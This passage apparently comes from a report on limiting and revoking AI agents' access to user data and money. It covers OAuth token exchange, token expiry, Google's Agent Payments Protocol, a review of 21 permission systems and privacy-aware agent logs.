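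A cancellation is harder to pass on than a limit. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a service exchange one access pass for another, which may grant less access. The standard lets implementers decide whether cancelling the original pass also cancels the passes made from it. If a user cancels Muse's access, the courier's pass could therefore keep working until it expires.

Short expiry times reduce this problem. If the user withdraws consent at a random moment, a forgotten pass that lasts a day keeps working for 12 hours on average, while one that lasts an hour keeps working for 30 minutes. The agents can renew passes automatically, without extra prompts for the user, and the issuing service can refuse to renew them after the user withdraws.

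Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies similar limits to money. Before leaving an agent to shop alone, the user signs a record of what it may buy, with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. A version for sellers could include a minimum price, so that the buyer's side could see that an offer $100 below it was invalid. But this would also reveal the seller's lowest price, which would weaken their bargaining position. An intermediary such as Marketplace could check offers against the minimum without revealing it.

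Researchers know much less about how well such controls work in practice. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, none came with a proof that its enforcement was correct. Two had a formal analysis of their design, but not of their software. No system fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on an AI's judgement. Researchers could test this directly by asking users to withdraw permission halfway through a task, then counting how many agents stopped and how many copies of the data remained.

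Users also need to know who has received their data. An agent's logs can show this, but a full record of its dealings is itself a privacy risk because it describes the user's life and the people in it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest showing each reader only what they need and deleting routine entries sooner than evidence of a fault. A seller would often need only one line, such as "Sam has your address, sent September 27." The agent could not make Sam forget the address, but the seller would know whom to ask about it.
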